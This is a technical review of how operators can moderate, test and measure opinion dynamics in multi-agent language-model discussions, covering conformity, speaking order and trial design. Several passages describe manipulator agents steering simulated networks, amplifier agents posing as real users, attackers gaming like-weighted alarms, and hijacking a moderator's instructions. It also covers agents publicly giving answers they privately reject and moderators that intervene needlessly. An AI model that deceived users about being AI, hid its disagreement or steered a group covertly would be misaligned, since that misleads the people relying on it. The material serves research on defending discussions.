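Once two camps are entrenched, telling agents to consider opposing arguments is a better first step than adding links between them, and giving them neutral information is the next best option. If the operator adds links, net opinion needs as much attention as variance, because variance can also fall when one camp absorbs the other. Agents should also keep access to their original reasons, so that those in a minority do not abandon a good argument just because more opponents can now reach them.

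## Moderating the discussion

An operator can also intervene in the conversation by adding a moderator agent, holding back some messages, or setting rules about who speaks and for how long. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing seven interventions in one simulated social network. Some of the seven change what agents read, so the test also compares moderation with wider exposure.

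### Seven interventions in one network

Each agent in the network has a stance from -1 to +1, a level of stubbornness and a level of activity. At each step the program picks one agent to write a post. The chance that it picks agent $i$ is

$$\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's activity, between 0 and 1. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments) writes the post. It then gives each of the author's followers a new stance, based on the post, the follower's old stance and its stubbornness. The researchers took connections and starting stances from Twitter and Reddit data, and added an artificial network as a check. All results are averages over ten runs.

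Some runs included manipulators, usually six. These were agents fixed at -1 or +1 with the highest possible activity. The researchers spread them across communities on both sides, where they pushed other agents further in the direction those agents already leaned.

The interventions were:

- **Neutral moderators:** agents that stay at 0 and post as actively as possible.
- **Contrarian moderators:** equally active agents that post from the extreme opposite to their readers' side.
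- **Neutral posts:** balanced messages from outside the group, shown next to the post an agent is reading.
- **Random earlier posts:** messages from earlier in the run, shown in the same way.
- **Added links:** a few new, randomly chosen agents for each agent to read.
- **Filtering:** each reader ignores half the posts by authors whose stance is beyond 0.5 in either direction.
- **Raised activity:** the same small increase in activity for everyone.

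The study presents its comparisons as curves and discusses only some of them individually. A dash marks a case that it doesn't discuss individually. The last column suggests what an operator would see in the log if the intervention were failing.

| Intervention | Without manipulators | With manipulators | Sign of failure in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral moderators | Little change, or a small reduction in polarization | Reduced polarization | Readers' stances stay the same after the moderator posts |
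| Contrarian moderators | Less effective, and sometimes increased polarization | Reduced it, generally more than neutral moderators in highly polarized groups | Mild readers become more extreme, or the moderator keeps changing sides |
| Neutral posts | — | Reduced it | Agents never refer to the posts |
| Random earlier posts | Among the more effective | Reduced it | A few authors supply most of the sample |
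| Added links | — | Reduced it | Variance falls while net opinion moves toward one pole |
| Filtering | — | Reduced it | One camp loses far more messages than the other |
| Raised activity | — | Reduced it noticeably | More messages, but the same arguments |

The contrarian moderators did well in one setting and badly in the other because their rule considers only which side the readers are on. If $R$ is the set of agents that read the moderator, its stance is

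$$x_m(t)=-\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in R}x_j(t-1)\Bigr)$$

If three readers are at +0.1, +0.2 and +0.1, their positions sum to +0.4, so the contrarian moderator posts at -1. Suppose each reader moves halfway toward any post it reads. The three end up at -0.45, -0.4 and -0.45, and their extremity (average distance from 0) rises from 0.13 to 0.43. A neutral moderator, which posts at 0, would have lowered it to 0.07. If all three readers had started at +0.9, the contrarian moderator would have brought them to -0.05 and the neutral one only to +0.45. A moderator that posted at the opposite of its readers' mean (-0.13 in the first group) would avoid the overshoot, but the study didn't test one.

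Raising everyone's activity works because the manipulators are already at the maximum. In a group of 100 agents where six manipulators have an activity of 1 and the other 94 agents have an activity of 0.1, the manipulators write 39% of the posts. If everyone else rises to 0.4, the manipulators' share falls to 14%. Filtering is weaker in this example, since ignoring half of the manipulators' posts still leaves them with 24% of what agents read. Showing agents random earlier posts wouldn't reduce the manipulators' share at all, because the program draws those posts from a pool in which manipulators wrote 39%.

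Another drawback is that the rule filters posts by how extreme the author's stance is, regardless of whether the post is right. In a group discussing whether the Earth is flat, it would suppress half the posts of every agent that firmly said no.

The interventions reduced the damage, but generally not to the level seen in the same network without manipulators or interventions. Results with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek followed the same general pattern, though polarization grew at different speeds.

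Part of the remaining gap may come from the manipulators' own fixed stances, which the study includes in its measures. In a group of 100 with a variance of 0.10, fixing three agents at each pole raises the variance to about 0.15 even if no other agent changes its stance. Neutral moderators lower the variance in the same way, because their own stances are fixed at 0.

The prompt that updated the agents' stances put the word "Supporting" in front of every post, including posts against the proposal. This may have biased some updates and so may also have affected the results.

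The experiment also left the manipulators in place throughout. An operator who can identify a fixed agent would do better to remove it, although De Marzo and colleagues found that a group can stay in the position it was pushed into even after the agent is gone.

### A team that replies during the discussion

A single moderator may be too slow or too easily outnumbered to counter a coordinated attack. *EvoCorps* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a team of agents with four roles. An analyst watches the discussion and raises alarms. A strategist plans the response, using a record of what worked before. A leader retrieves evidence, drafts several replies and picks the best. Amplifiers then spread the chosen reply in the voices of ordinary users, experts and community figures.

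The analyst's instructions list three triggers for an intervention: extremism of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, sentiment below 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, or negative comments with many likes. The analyst weights each comment by its likes plus one, so an extreme comment with 50 likes among ten others with none gets 51/61 of the weight, or 84%. This weighting directs attention to what people endorse, but it also lets attackers influence whether an intervention is triggered by adding likes. The attackers in the experiment did this by upvoting two hostile comments in each round.

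The simulation had 50 ordinary users, run on GPT-4.1-nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash, who read and discussed news for 30 steps. In three of the four conditions, malicious agents amplified distorted versions of real stories. For each negative story, 15 malicious identities posted hostile comments. One of these three conditions had no defense, one had a fact-checker, and one had EvoCorps. The fact-checker acted after a delay of three steps and removed posts it judged false with more than 90% confidence.

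GPT-4o-mini graded the ordinary users' comments for sentiment, extremity of viewpoint and logical fallacies, and a separate tool scored toxicity. The table shows the results at step 30 on scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better for sentiment and lower is better for the other measures.

| Condition | Sentiment | Toxicity | Extremity | Comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 33.4 | 8.2 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
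| Attack, no defense | 25.1 | 9.7 | 45.1 | 37.2 |
| Attack, delayed fact-checking | 29.0 | 8.7 | 41.8 | 32.2 |
| Attack, EvoCorps | 39.2 | 7.9 | 31.1 | 21.7 |

EvoCorps lowered extremity by 14 points, compared with about 3 for the fact-checker. Unlike the seven interventions above, it brought the group's extremity well below the level reached without an attack. But the attack had raised extremity by only 0.4 points, so on this measure EvoCorps mostly reduced extremity that would have developed without any attackers.

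The researchers then removed one role at a time. Without the amplifiers, extremity was 43.2, almost as high as with no defense. It was 41.9 without the leader, 41.0 without the strategist and 33.5 without the analyst. Removing the analyst mainly made the results less stable, raising the standard deviation of sentiment from 2.0 to 5.3.

These results suggest that the number of amplifiers matters a great deal. The strategist's instructions call for at least 30 amplifiers in the most extreme cases, and at least 1.5 times as many if the discussion is also very active. That would mean at least 45 amplifiers in a discussion among 50 users. Numbers alone may not be enough, since the benefit also shrank without the leader or the strategist. But the strategist chooses how many amplifiers to send, so removing it may have changed the quantity of replies as well as their quality.

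The comparison with the fact-checker is not quite fair either, because EvoCorps could answer hostile comments as they appeared, while the fact-checker judged news posts after a delay. Testing a fact-checker with no delay would have shown how much of EvoCorps's advantage came from speed.

It is also unclear whether EvoCorps changed the users' opinions. The extremity score measures only how extreme a comment's wording is, and the researchers didn't ask the users for their opinions in private. If such a team were failing to change opinions, comments would become milder while the amplifiers were posting and return to their old tone when they stopped, while private stances would stay the same throughout. Another warning sign would be amplifiers writing most of what the group reads.

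Lin and colleagues prompted the amplifiers to sound like real people. They oppose such deception outside a simulation and say that real systems should identify their agents as AI. But they didn't test amplifiers labeled as AI, which might persuade less.

### Moderators that can't stay quiet

An AI moderator may intervene at the wrong times. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, placed facilitators in discussions among agents built on small open models. The facilitators intervened even when nothing was wrong, which appeared to derail discussions much as overactive moderation does among people. Telling them to follow different strategies changed the discussions somewhat but did not stop the unnecessary interventions.

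If a moderator replies to nine messages in ten regardless of their tone, it isn't judging which ones need a reply. An operator can avoid this problem by calling the moderator only when an alarm goes off. The moderator should then speak much more often in heated rounds than in calm ones, which the operator can check in the log.

A moderator can also guide agents privately. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) describes simulated teams handling accidents, in which agents drifted from their roles as the dialogue grew longer. A moderator agent corrected them with guidance that the other agents never saw. According to the paper, this leaves the public record uncontaminated, but the guidance still affects what the agents say. If the log omits the guidance, a reader would credit the agents with a consistency that came from the moderator. In a polarized group, keeping agents in their roles could also keep them divided.

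### Private first answers

Some useful rules need no moderator. The simplest is to collect each agent's answer before it reads the others', because answers given after that are no longer independent.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) measured how quickly that independence disappears. Groups of three agents answered questions from a set of 2,400, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. The researchers also interrupted agents that were about to change their answer, after they had read the messages but before they had written any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the interrupted agents in debates already gave the answer they would eventually write, compared with 22% in the control. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B (52% against 35%). The reasoning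 an agent writes after reading its peers' messages may therefore justify a decision it has already made, so asking agents to explain why they changed their minds is a weak safeguard.

In two of the three models, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the agents' first answers, and in the third it raised accuracy by less. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. An operator should record the first vote and report it next to the final one. If unanimity keeps rising while accuracy on test questions stays flat, the agents are copying one another.

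First answers are of little use if agents with a different view never voice it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a private answer in every round, so that they could see how often each one publicly sided with a majority it disagreed with. They describe a group with three rates:

- $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
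- $a$ is how often an agent that does so also gives that answer in private.
- $\gamma$ is how often agents facing dissent switch from wrong to right, minus how often they switch from right to wrong.

In their model, a small minority with the right answer is multiplied each round by

$$\Lambda=1-ca+(1-c)\gamma$$

It grows only if $c$ is below the critical value

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

Suppose a log contains 40 occasions on which an agent privately disagreed with the majority. The agent stated the majority's answer on 20 of them, and in 12 of those 20 cases its private answer then changed to match. Then $c=0.5$ and $a=0.6$. If $\gamma=0.3$, the critical value of $c$ is 0.33, and the correct minority shrinks by 15% a round. If an instruction to answer honestly lowered $c$ to 0.2 and changed nothing else, the minority would grow by 12% a round.

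Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on problems where each agent held only some of the clues. Agents withheld less when instructed to answer honestly and more when instructed to value cohesion. Discussion helped less the further a group's $c$ was above its critical value. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks and was unclear on the third.

Honesty instructions have limits, though. When the researchers forced agents to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini groups improved. Agents on the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they privately adopted the majority's answer more often and mainly shared evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion, but it might also make individual answers worse, so I would first try instructing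 agents to share evidence against their own choice.

For a question of opinion, an operator can estimate $c$ and $a$ but not $\gamma$, because there is no correct answer to move toward. A high $c$ still suggests that the transcript understates disagreement. Recording the facts behind each private answer also helps, because an agent may give up its conclusion but keep the fact that supported it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that yielded to a majority still represented their original premise.

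### How long to let agents talk

*Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) provides early evidence that discussions should be short. Three Llama-3-70B agents with expert personas worked on a shared draft until they all agreed or, after five turns, until a majority did. The program stopped the discussion after seven turns. Most groups agreed within three turns, and many accepted the first draft.

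Becker then compared short and long discussions, and gave the same questions to a single model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Turns until agreement | Ethical questions, group | Ethical questions, single model | Strategy questions, group | Strategy questions, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 82.9 | 62.2 | 57.8 |
| 2–3 | 86.5 | 79.1 | 62.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 or more | 47.1 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 44.6 |

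Becker calls the fall on ethical questions "alignment collapse". Harder questions took longer, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain the fall, since the single model lost only six points on the same questions. On strategy questions, which require several steps of reasoning, the groups that talked longest did best.

The comparison can't show that stopping earlier would have helped. The groups decided when to end their discussions, so the long discussions were those in which someone kept objecting. The figures also come from a single run on a small set of ethical questions, and few discussions lasted four turns.

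In most later tests, extra rounds added little. *L-MAD* (2026) found that accuracy on legal reasoning gradually declined with more rounds. In *M3MAD-Bench*, accuracy leveled off or fluctuated as rounds increased, while increasing the number of agents from two to six raised it from 53.4% to 56.6% on mathematics. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites one study in which accuracy peaked in the second round and another in which it peaked around the fourth. When Batra and colleagues extended some debates to twelve rounds, the agents' errors became more alike than in the control, and three agents together provided little more than one independent opinion.

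Agents do not always agree quickly, however. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), only 24.3% of debates ended after one round, and 36.7% ran for five or more. Agents sometimes recovered from a mistake in longer debates, but most of the failures also occurred there. The log of a long debate is therefore worth inspecting, though the answer may still be correct.

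A limit of three or four rounds seems a sensible default for questions with a correct answer. There is less evidence for questions of opinion, although much of the change in opinion in paired discussions came in the first two rounds. The limit is too low if agents are still raising new arguments when it takes effect, and too high if late rounds only repeat earlier points or if answers to test questions keep changing from right to wrong.

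An operator could also choose when to stop based on how the discussion develops. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule in which a language model scores agreement after every round, and the program stops once the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold. This saves computing on easy questions. But the usual guarantees for such a test assume independent observations, whereas each round of a debate responds to the last. The rule also measures agreement rather than correctness, so it could stop the discussion just as all the agents settle on a wrong answer. Comparing the final answer with the agents' private first answers would help to catch this, and a sudden agreement on an answer that few of them started with is worth checking.

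### Who speaks first

When agents speak one after another, only the first speaks without having read the others. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied the effect of speaking order in groups of one stronger and two weaker agents, using ten pairs of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions. In debates where the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one side's answer, the stronger agent's answer won 79.8% of the time when that agent spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last.

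Telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable recovered some of the loss. When that agent spoke last, the instruction raised its share of wins by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, so an agreeable persona can do more harm than a bad position in the speaking order.

Speaking order can affect whose proposals a group accepts. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had agents plan a trip together and rotated them through three speaking positions. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers, who already knew what the others wanted, more often than those from the first. When their preferences aligned, the order made no significant difference.

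The effect of speaking order may also fade as a debate continues. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. Early attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence leaned toward whichever party's agent spoke first, and stopping after one round would have preserved that bias. By the closing remarks, attitudes were much the same in all six orders.

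These results favor having all agents write their first answers simultaneously and then rotating the speaking order during the discussion. If the final answer matches the first speaker's initial answer much more often than the other agents' initial answers, the rotation isn't working. An operator who can't rotate the order within a discussion can run it several times with different orders and see whether the result changes.

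### Summaries and message length

As a discussion grows, agents have more text to read. Becker cites earlier work by Du and colleagues in which agents performed better with a summary of a long discussion than with the full text. Summaries can also keep one talkative agent from filling everyone's prompt. In Becker's own experiments, agents agreed slightly more with longer messages when summarizing news (a correlation of 0.17), but message length had little or no effect on agreement in most other tasks. A strict word limit is therefore more useful for saving space than for stopping one agent from dominating.

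Summarizing the discussion creates a new risk, because whoever writes the summary decides which arguments to keep. The summary should list every position that an agent still holds, with the best reason for it and the number of agents that hold it. The log should include both the summary and the original messages. If the summary drops a position that an agent still gives in private, it makes the agents appear to agree more than they do.

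Restricting what agents see has mixed effects. In one of Becker's arrangements, each agent saw only part of the discussion, and groups took 7.0 messages to agree, compared with 4.8 when everyone saw everything. The quality of the answers was similar. In another arrangement, a central agent consulted two others that never saw each other's messages. These groups answered 87.1% of the ethical questions correctly, compared with 82–83% in the other arrangements and 80.7% for a single model. The gain is modest given the variation between runs, but keeping the consultants apart prevents them from copying each other. It also makes the central agent the most important one to monitor, because its errors reach the whole group.

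Tsirmpas and colleagues use a measure that can detect repetitive messages. It compares every pair of comments, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, and subtracts the average overlap from 1. A low score means agents are repeating themselves or one another. A very high score can also be a bad sign, because agents that respond to each other usually reuse some of the same words.

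## Deciding whether to intervene and testing the result

Agents that agree after an intervention may share an error that one of them would otherwise have caught, so agreement alone doesn't show that the intervention helped. Before acting on an alarm, an operator needs to know how much disagreement the task calls for and how likely the alarm is to be correct.

### Agreement without evidence

Agents can become unanimous even when neither option is better. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) had groups of agents choose between two meaningless options, each named with a single letter. Half the agents started with each option, and nobody told them to agree. They then updated one at a time after seeing the whole group's choices, as in the experiment with 100 pairs of opinions described earlier. The program swapped the letters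 at random so that a model's bias toward one letter couldn't decide the outcome. In groups of 50, agents on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, while agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

Their choices followed the same curve as in that experiment, with the model's own leaning $h$ at zero. The remaining number, $\beta$, is what the researchers call the majority force. At $\beta=2$, an agent that sees 60% of the others supporting an option will choose it 69% of the time, so a small lead grows. For most models the force weakened in larger groups. A group of $N$ agents could become unanimous in a reasonable time only if

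$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N$$

which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. This gives each model a size limit:

| Model | Largest group likely to become unanimous |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026, but its preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), used models from 2023 and 2024. The limits rose with the models' benchmark scores, so they are probably higher for current models. The limits are less exact for large groups because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents.

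A group above its limit splits unevenly. At the limit for Llama 3 70B, the formula predicts that about 96% of the agents will be on one side, so the limit is roughly the group size at which a small minority begins to persist.

Conforming to the majority is harmless and often convenient when the choice is arbitrary, but dangerous when one answer is better. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up experiment in which models judged simple images, for instance by matching the length of a line. The models were always right when asked alone, but began giving wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers. They conformed more when the group supposedly consisted of scientists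 or judges than when it consisted of children or chatbots.

When agents converge in a real discussion, some of their changes are good and some are bad. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice questions, then looked at cases where the agents disagreed. Some agents kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone, but switched to another agent's answer when they saw what the others had chosen. Of 960 such switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A monitor that tracked only agreement would have counted all 960 as progress.

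### When disagreement is worth keeping

The value of disagreement depends on what the group is for.

| Task | What disagreement contributes | What to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary choice, such as a naming convention | Nothing, once the group has chosen | Quick agreement |
| A question with a checkable answer | A sign that someone should check | Accuracy, whatever the level of agreement |
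| Review or error-finding | Objections that may turn out to be right | An answer to every objection before the group drops it |
| A question of value | Positions that reasonable people hold | No position lost without a reason |
| A simulated public | Realism | The spread found in surveys of the real public |

A drop in agreement may be the most valuable moment in a review team's discussion. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that successful debates on logic problems depended less on maintaining majority agreement than on agents' willingness to revise a wrong consensus. An operator who calmed the discussion whenever variance rose would interrupt some of these corrections. But *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that debate can also suppress a minority that is right, and that existing methods can't distinguish the two situations. An operator who can check an answer should therefore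 do so instead of managing the level of agreement.

### Who should choose the target

Ohagi declined to name a desirable distribution of opinions. Diversity is good on some topics, but society would not benefit from an even split on whether discriminating against minorities is good. Ohagi concluded that the ideal depends on the topic and the culture, and "must be decided by discussions within each society."

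For a team of ten agents checking invoices, the operator seems the right one to decide whether to intervene, because it knows the task and pays for the mistakes. This argument is much weaker for a platform whose posts reach the public. An operator could call a group of agents "polarized" whenever they criticized its products, then log the intervention as a success.

Affected users have a better claim in that case, since they live with the results, but finding them all is difficult. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model wrote consensus statements for groups of people. When the model used only some members' views, those left out tended to dissent. A vote among the users of an agent platform would also have to count owners rather than agents.

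A public process, such as a regulator's consultation or a citizens' assembly, can include people who don't use the platform. But it is slow and could hardly set a target for every topic that agents might discuss. It is better suited to setting limits, such as which questions an operator must never steer.

Much of this dispute disappears if the target concerns how agents discuss a question rather than what opinions they end up with. An operator can require that every position agents hold in private also appears in the discussion, and that each camp reads messages from all the others. People who disagree about the right distribution of opinions could still accept both rules. The rules don't settle the whole dispute, because in Ohagi's example most people would want the group to reach a particular answer.

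If the operator of a simulated public steers the agents toward a chosen distribution of opinions, the final opinions reflect that choice and provide no evidence about the real public. The operator can adjust the set-up until it matches known survey results, but should then let the discussion run without intervening.

### What an intervention can damage

A moderator runs on a language model with its own leanings, so a message meant to be neutral may still push the group toward those leanings. A rigid moderator could make this worse. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that in mixed groups of people and AI agents, making the agents more persistent lowered the level of consensus by 9.6% but more than doubled a measure of the agents' influence on the content of that consensus.

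Operators can test for this bias with groups that start equally far from neutral on opposite sides. Suppose that groups starting at +0.5 and -0.5 stay there without a moderator, but end at +0.2 and -0.4 with one. The moderator has moved them toward neutral by 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. The difference between the two shifts comes from a push of 0.1 toward "against" in both groups. An operator could then change the moderator's model or restrict the moderator to asking for missing arguments.

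Another worry is that disagreement falls because a minority has gone quiet. Being right often doesn't prevent this. When Hao and colleagues controlled the answers that an agent saw from four others, its accuracy rose only from 5.6% with no correct answers to 14.0% with one, but reached 61.2% with two.

Hao and colleagues discouraged agents from adopting others' answers, whichever answer was right. This blocked good and bad changes alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Training agents to choose whom to consult looks more promising. *Group Perspective Matters* did this and tested the agents on mathematics problems unlike those in training. Correct minorities gave in to wrong majorities 18.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% in ordinary debate, and wrong minorities accepted a correct majority 82.5% of the time, compared with 73.9%. The training needs an answer key, so the method doesn't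 carry over directly to questions of opinion.

A simpler protection is to have agents read one message at a time. In the model by Mansuri and colleagues, a correct minority dies out if agents withhold dissent more often than a certain threshold, but that threshold exists only when each agent reads at least three others. An agent that reads one message at a time never faces a majority, so it can consider a lone dissenter's view on its merits. Nobody seems to have tested this as an intervention, but it would take little effort to try.

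Discussion and moderation also use computing power, sometimes for nothing. Hao and colleagues compared several ways of answering 4,900 questions:

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote by five agents | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after agents see the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
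| Vote after agents see answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full discussion used 57% more tokens (words or parts of words) than private reconsideration and was no more accurate. This test covered only one round with one fairly old model, and discussion has raised accuracy elsewhere. But the title of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, suggests that discussion may become less useful as models improve.

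The usual reply to this objection is that agents should discuss a question only when discussion might matter. The figures above already reflect this saving, because the agents had a second round only on the 21% of questions where their first answers differed. If they had discussed every question at the same length, the average would have been about 20,000 tokens. A moderator that joins only after an alarm saves tokens in the same way.

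Finally, relying on one moderator leaves a group vulnerable if that moderator fails or an attacker takes it over. In the simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, a neutral moderator differed from a fixed manipulator only in its stance, so an attacker who rewrote a moderator's instructions would turn it into a manipulator whose messages the whole group already read.

Several moderators running on different models are safer than one, provided they don't share instructions that an attacker could change in one place. The operator can also cap the share of messages that moderators write, score their stances like those of other agents, and let the discussion continue if they stop responding. A moderator that is open to influence might do less damage if it went wrong. Manipulators that were open to influence polarized the network much less than those with fixed stances, though they were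 also less active. But a camp could win such a moderator over.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an operator's alarm catches 80% of the groups that polarize and wrongly flags 5% of the others. How much the operator should trust a flag depends on how common polarization is.

| | If 10% polarize | If 1% polarize |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that polarize | 100 | 10 |
| Genuine alarms | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49.5 |
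| All alarms | 125 | 57.5 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 64% | 14% |

The alarm is equally good in both columns, but only about 8 of 58 alarms in the second are correct, because that column has many more healthy groups that can be flagged by mistake.

The 5% figure is not pessimistic. With 20 baseline runs, the three-standard-deviation rule described earlier gives 4.3 false alarms per 1,000 checks, so checking one measure for ten rounds would flag up to about 4% of healthy groups. Checking four measures could flag many more.

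To find out which column applies, a person has to read a random sample of groups, including some that never set off the alarm. Reading only flagged groups would show how many alarms were correct, but not how many polarized groups the alarm missed.

Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are genuine, $B$ the benefit of intervening in a group that is polarizing, and $H$ the harm of intervening in a healthy one, including the cost of computing. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile if $pB>(1-p)H$, or

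$$\frac{B}{H}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The benefit has to be more than 0.56 times the harm if 10% of groups polarize, and more than 6.2 times the harm if 1% do.

A contrarian moderator can backfire in mild groups. In the earlier example, it lowered the extremity of three strongly committed readers by 0.85 and raised that of three mild readers by 0.30, so the benefit was 2.8 times the harm. Using it on every alarm would help overall if 10% of groups polarized, but would do net harm if only 1% did, because it would remove 6.8 points of extremity from the eight polarizing groups and add almost 15 to the healthy ones.

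#### Acting at once or confirming first

A second check can make a rare problem much easier to identify. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it reduces the 57.5 alarms to about nine, of which 6.4 are genuine. The share of genuine alarms rises from 14% to 72%. However, the second check adds a delay and misses another 1.6 of the ten groups that have the problem.

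A second check is hard to make independent of the first. Measuring the same group again with the same scorer mostly repeats the first reading, including its mistakes. If half of the false alarms recurred, only 24% of the confirmed alarms would be genuine, even if the check confirmed every genuine one. A useful second check relies on different evidence, such as the agents' private answers if the alarm came from public messages, or a person's reading of the last two rounds.

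The inequality divides the possible responses according to what they would do to a healthy group:

| Response | Possible harm to a healthy group | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the group's state, measure every round, collect private answers | A few more queries | On any alarm |
| Add a missing argument, with evidence | Slightly longer prompts | On any alarm |
| Add a neutral moderator for a few rounds | Extra computing, and a push toward the moderator's own leaning | On any alarm, if tests have shown that the leaning is small |
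| Tell agents to be open to opposing arguments | Agreeable models may give in too easily | After confirmation, unless the model is known to resist pressure |
| Add a contrarian moderator | Mild agents become more extreme | After confirmation, and only if stances are strong |
| Change who reads whom | One camp may absorb the other | After confirmation |
| Filter messages or remove an agent | The group may lose a correct objection | After a person has read the messages |

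The first two have small enough downsides to use even if only 14% of alarms are genuine. They also make it easier to wait for confirmation.

### Running a trial

If an operator intervenes whenever a group looks highly polarized, its polarization readings will usually fall afterward even if the intervention has no effect, because unusually high readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A trial accounts for this by leaving some equally polarized groups alone for comparison.

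1. **Assign whole runs at random.** Prepare the groups, then let a random number decide which ones receive the intervention. The unit is the run, because agents in one group influence each other. Fifty agents in one run count as one observation. If the operator plans to intervene only after an alarm, the assignment should happen when the alarm goes off.
2. **Include a dummy intervention.** For a moderator, this could be an agent that posts equally long messages on an unrelated subject. It shows whether the moderator's words matter or whether any interruption would have done the same. The no-discussion control answers a different question and doesn't replace it.
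3. **Fix the outcomes beforehand.** Choose one main measure, the round at which to take it and the rule for excluding broken runs. Testing eight independent measures at the 5% level gives a 34% chance that at least one will show an effect by luck. *Silent Dissent* is an example of the better practice, with tests registered in advance and repeated on four models.
4. **Check for over-convergence.** Compare private answers with public ones, count the distinct reasons that survive and track net opinion. It also helps to plant a correct dissenter in some groups and see whether its objection is still there at the end.
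5. **Measure accuracy on questions with known answers.** Count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, since the two can cancel out. In Hao and colleagues' data, moving from private reconsideration to full discussion corrected 107 group answers and spoiled another 107.
6. **Write down when to stop,** both for the trial and for later use.

The accuracy check can be the most demanding part. Hao and colleagues tested both methods on each of 4,900 questions and could still estimate the difference in accuracy only to within 0.6 percentage points either way. A few dozen test questions are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not a gradual loss.

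### How many runs a trial needs

Suppose the intervention should lower variance by 0.02, and that the variance of similar groups differs from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.03. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of runs in each condition is then approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=2\times7.85\times\left(\frac{0.03}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 35.3$$

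where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the change to detect. That means 36 runs with the intervention and 36 without. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, arrive at the same number for coding agents, where detecting an improvement of one percentage point takes 36 runs if scores vary by 1.5 points.

Studies of agent opinions commonly use 3 to 20 runs. The next table shows what trials of this size can detect when runs vary by 0.03, allowing for the extra uncertainty of small samples.

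| Runs per condition | Chance of detecting a change of 0.02 | Change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.092 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.061 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.040 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.027 |
| 36 | 80% | 0.020 |

A trial with five runs per condition would miss this effect about six times in seven, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there is no effect. Small trials can still detect large effects. For example, Bu and colleagues' planted arguments raised variance by around 0.05 or more with two memory systems, which 20 runs can detect easily.

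The number of runs needed also depends heavily on $\sigma$. In the discussion where Bu and colleagues' baseline had a $\sigma$ of 0.046, detecting a change of 0.02 would take 84 runs per condition. A pilot can estimate $\sigma$, but five runs are too few. The true value could be almost three times the estimate, and the trial would then need eight times as many runs as planned. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) allowed for this uncertainty by using 30 runs per configuration, over three times its calculated minimum.

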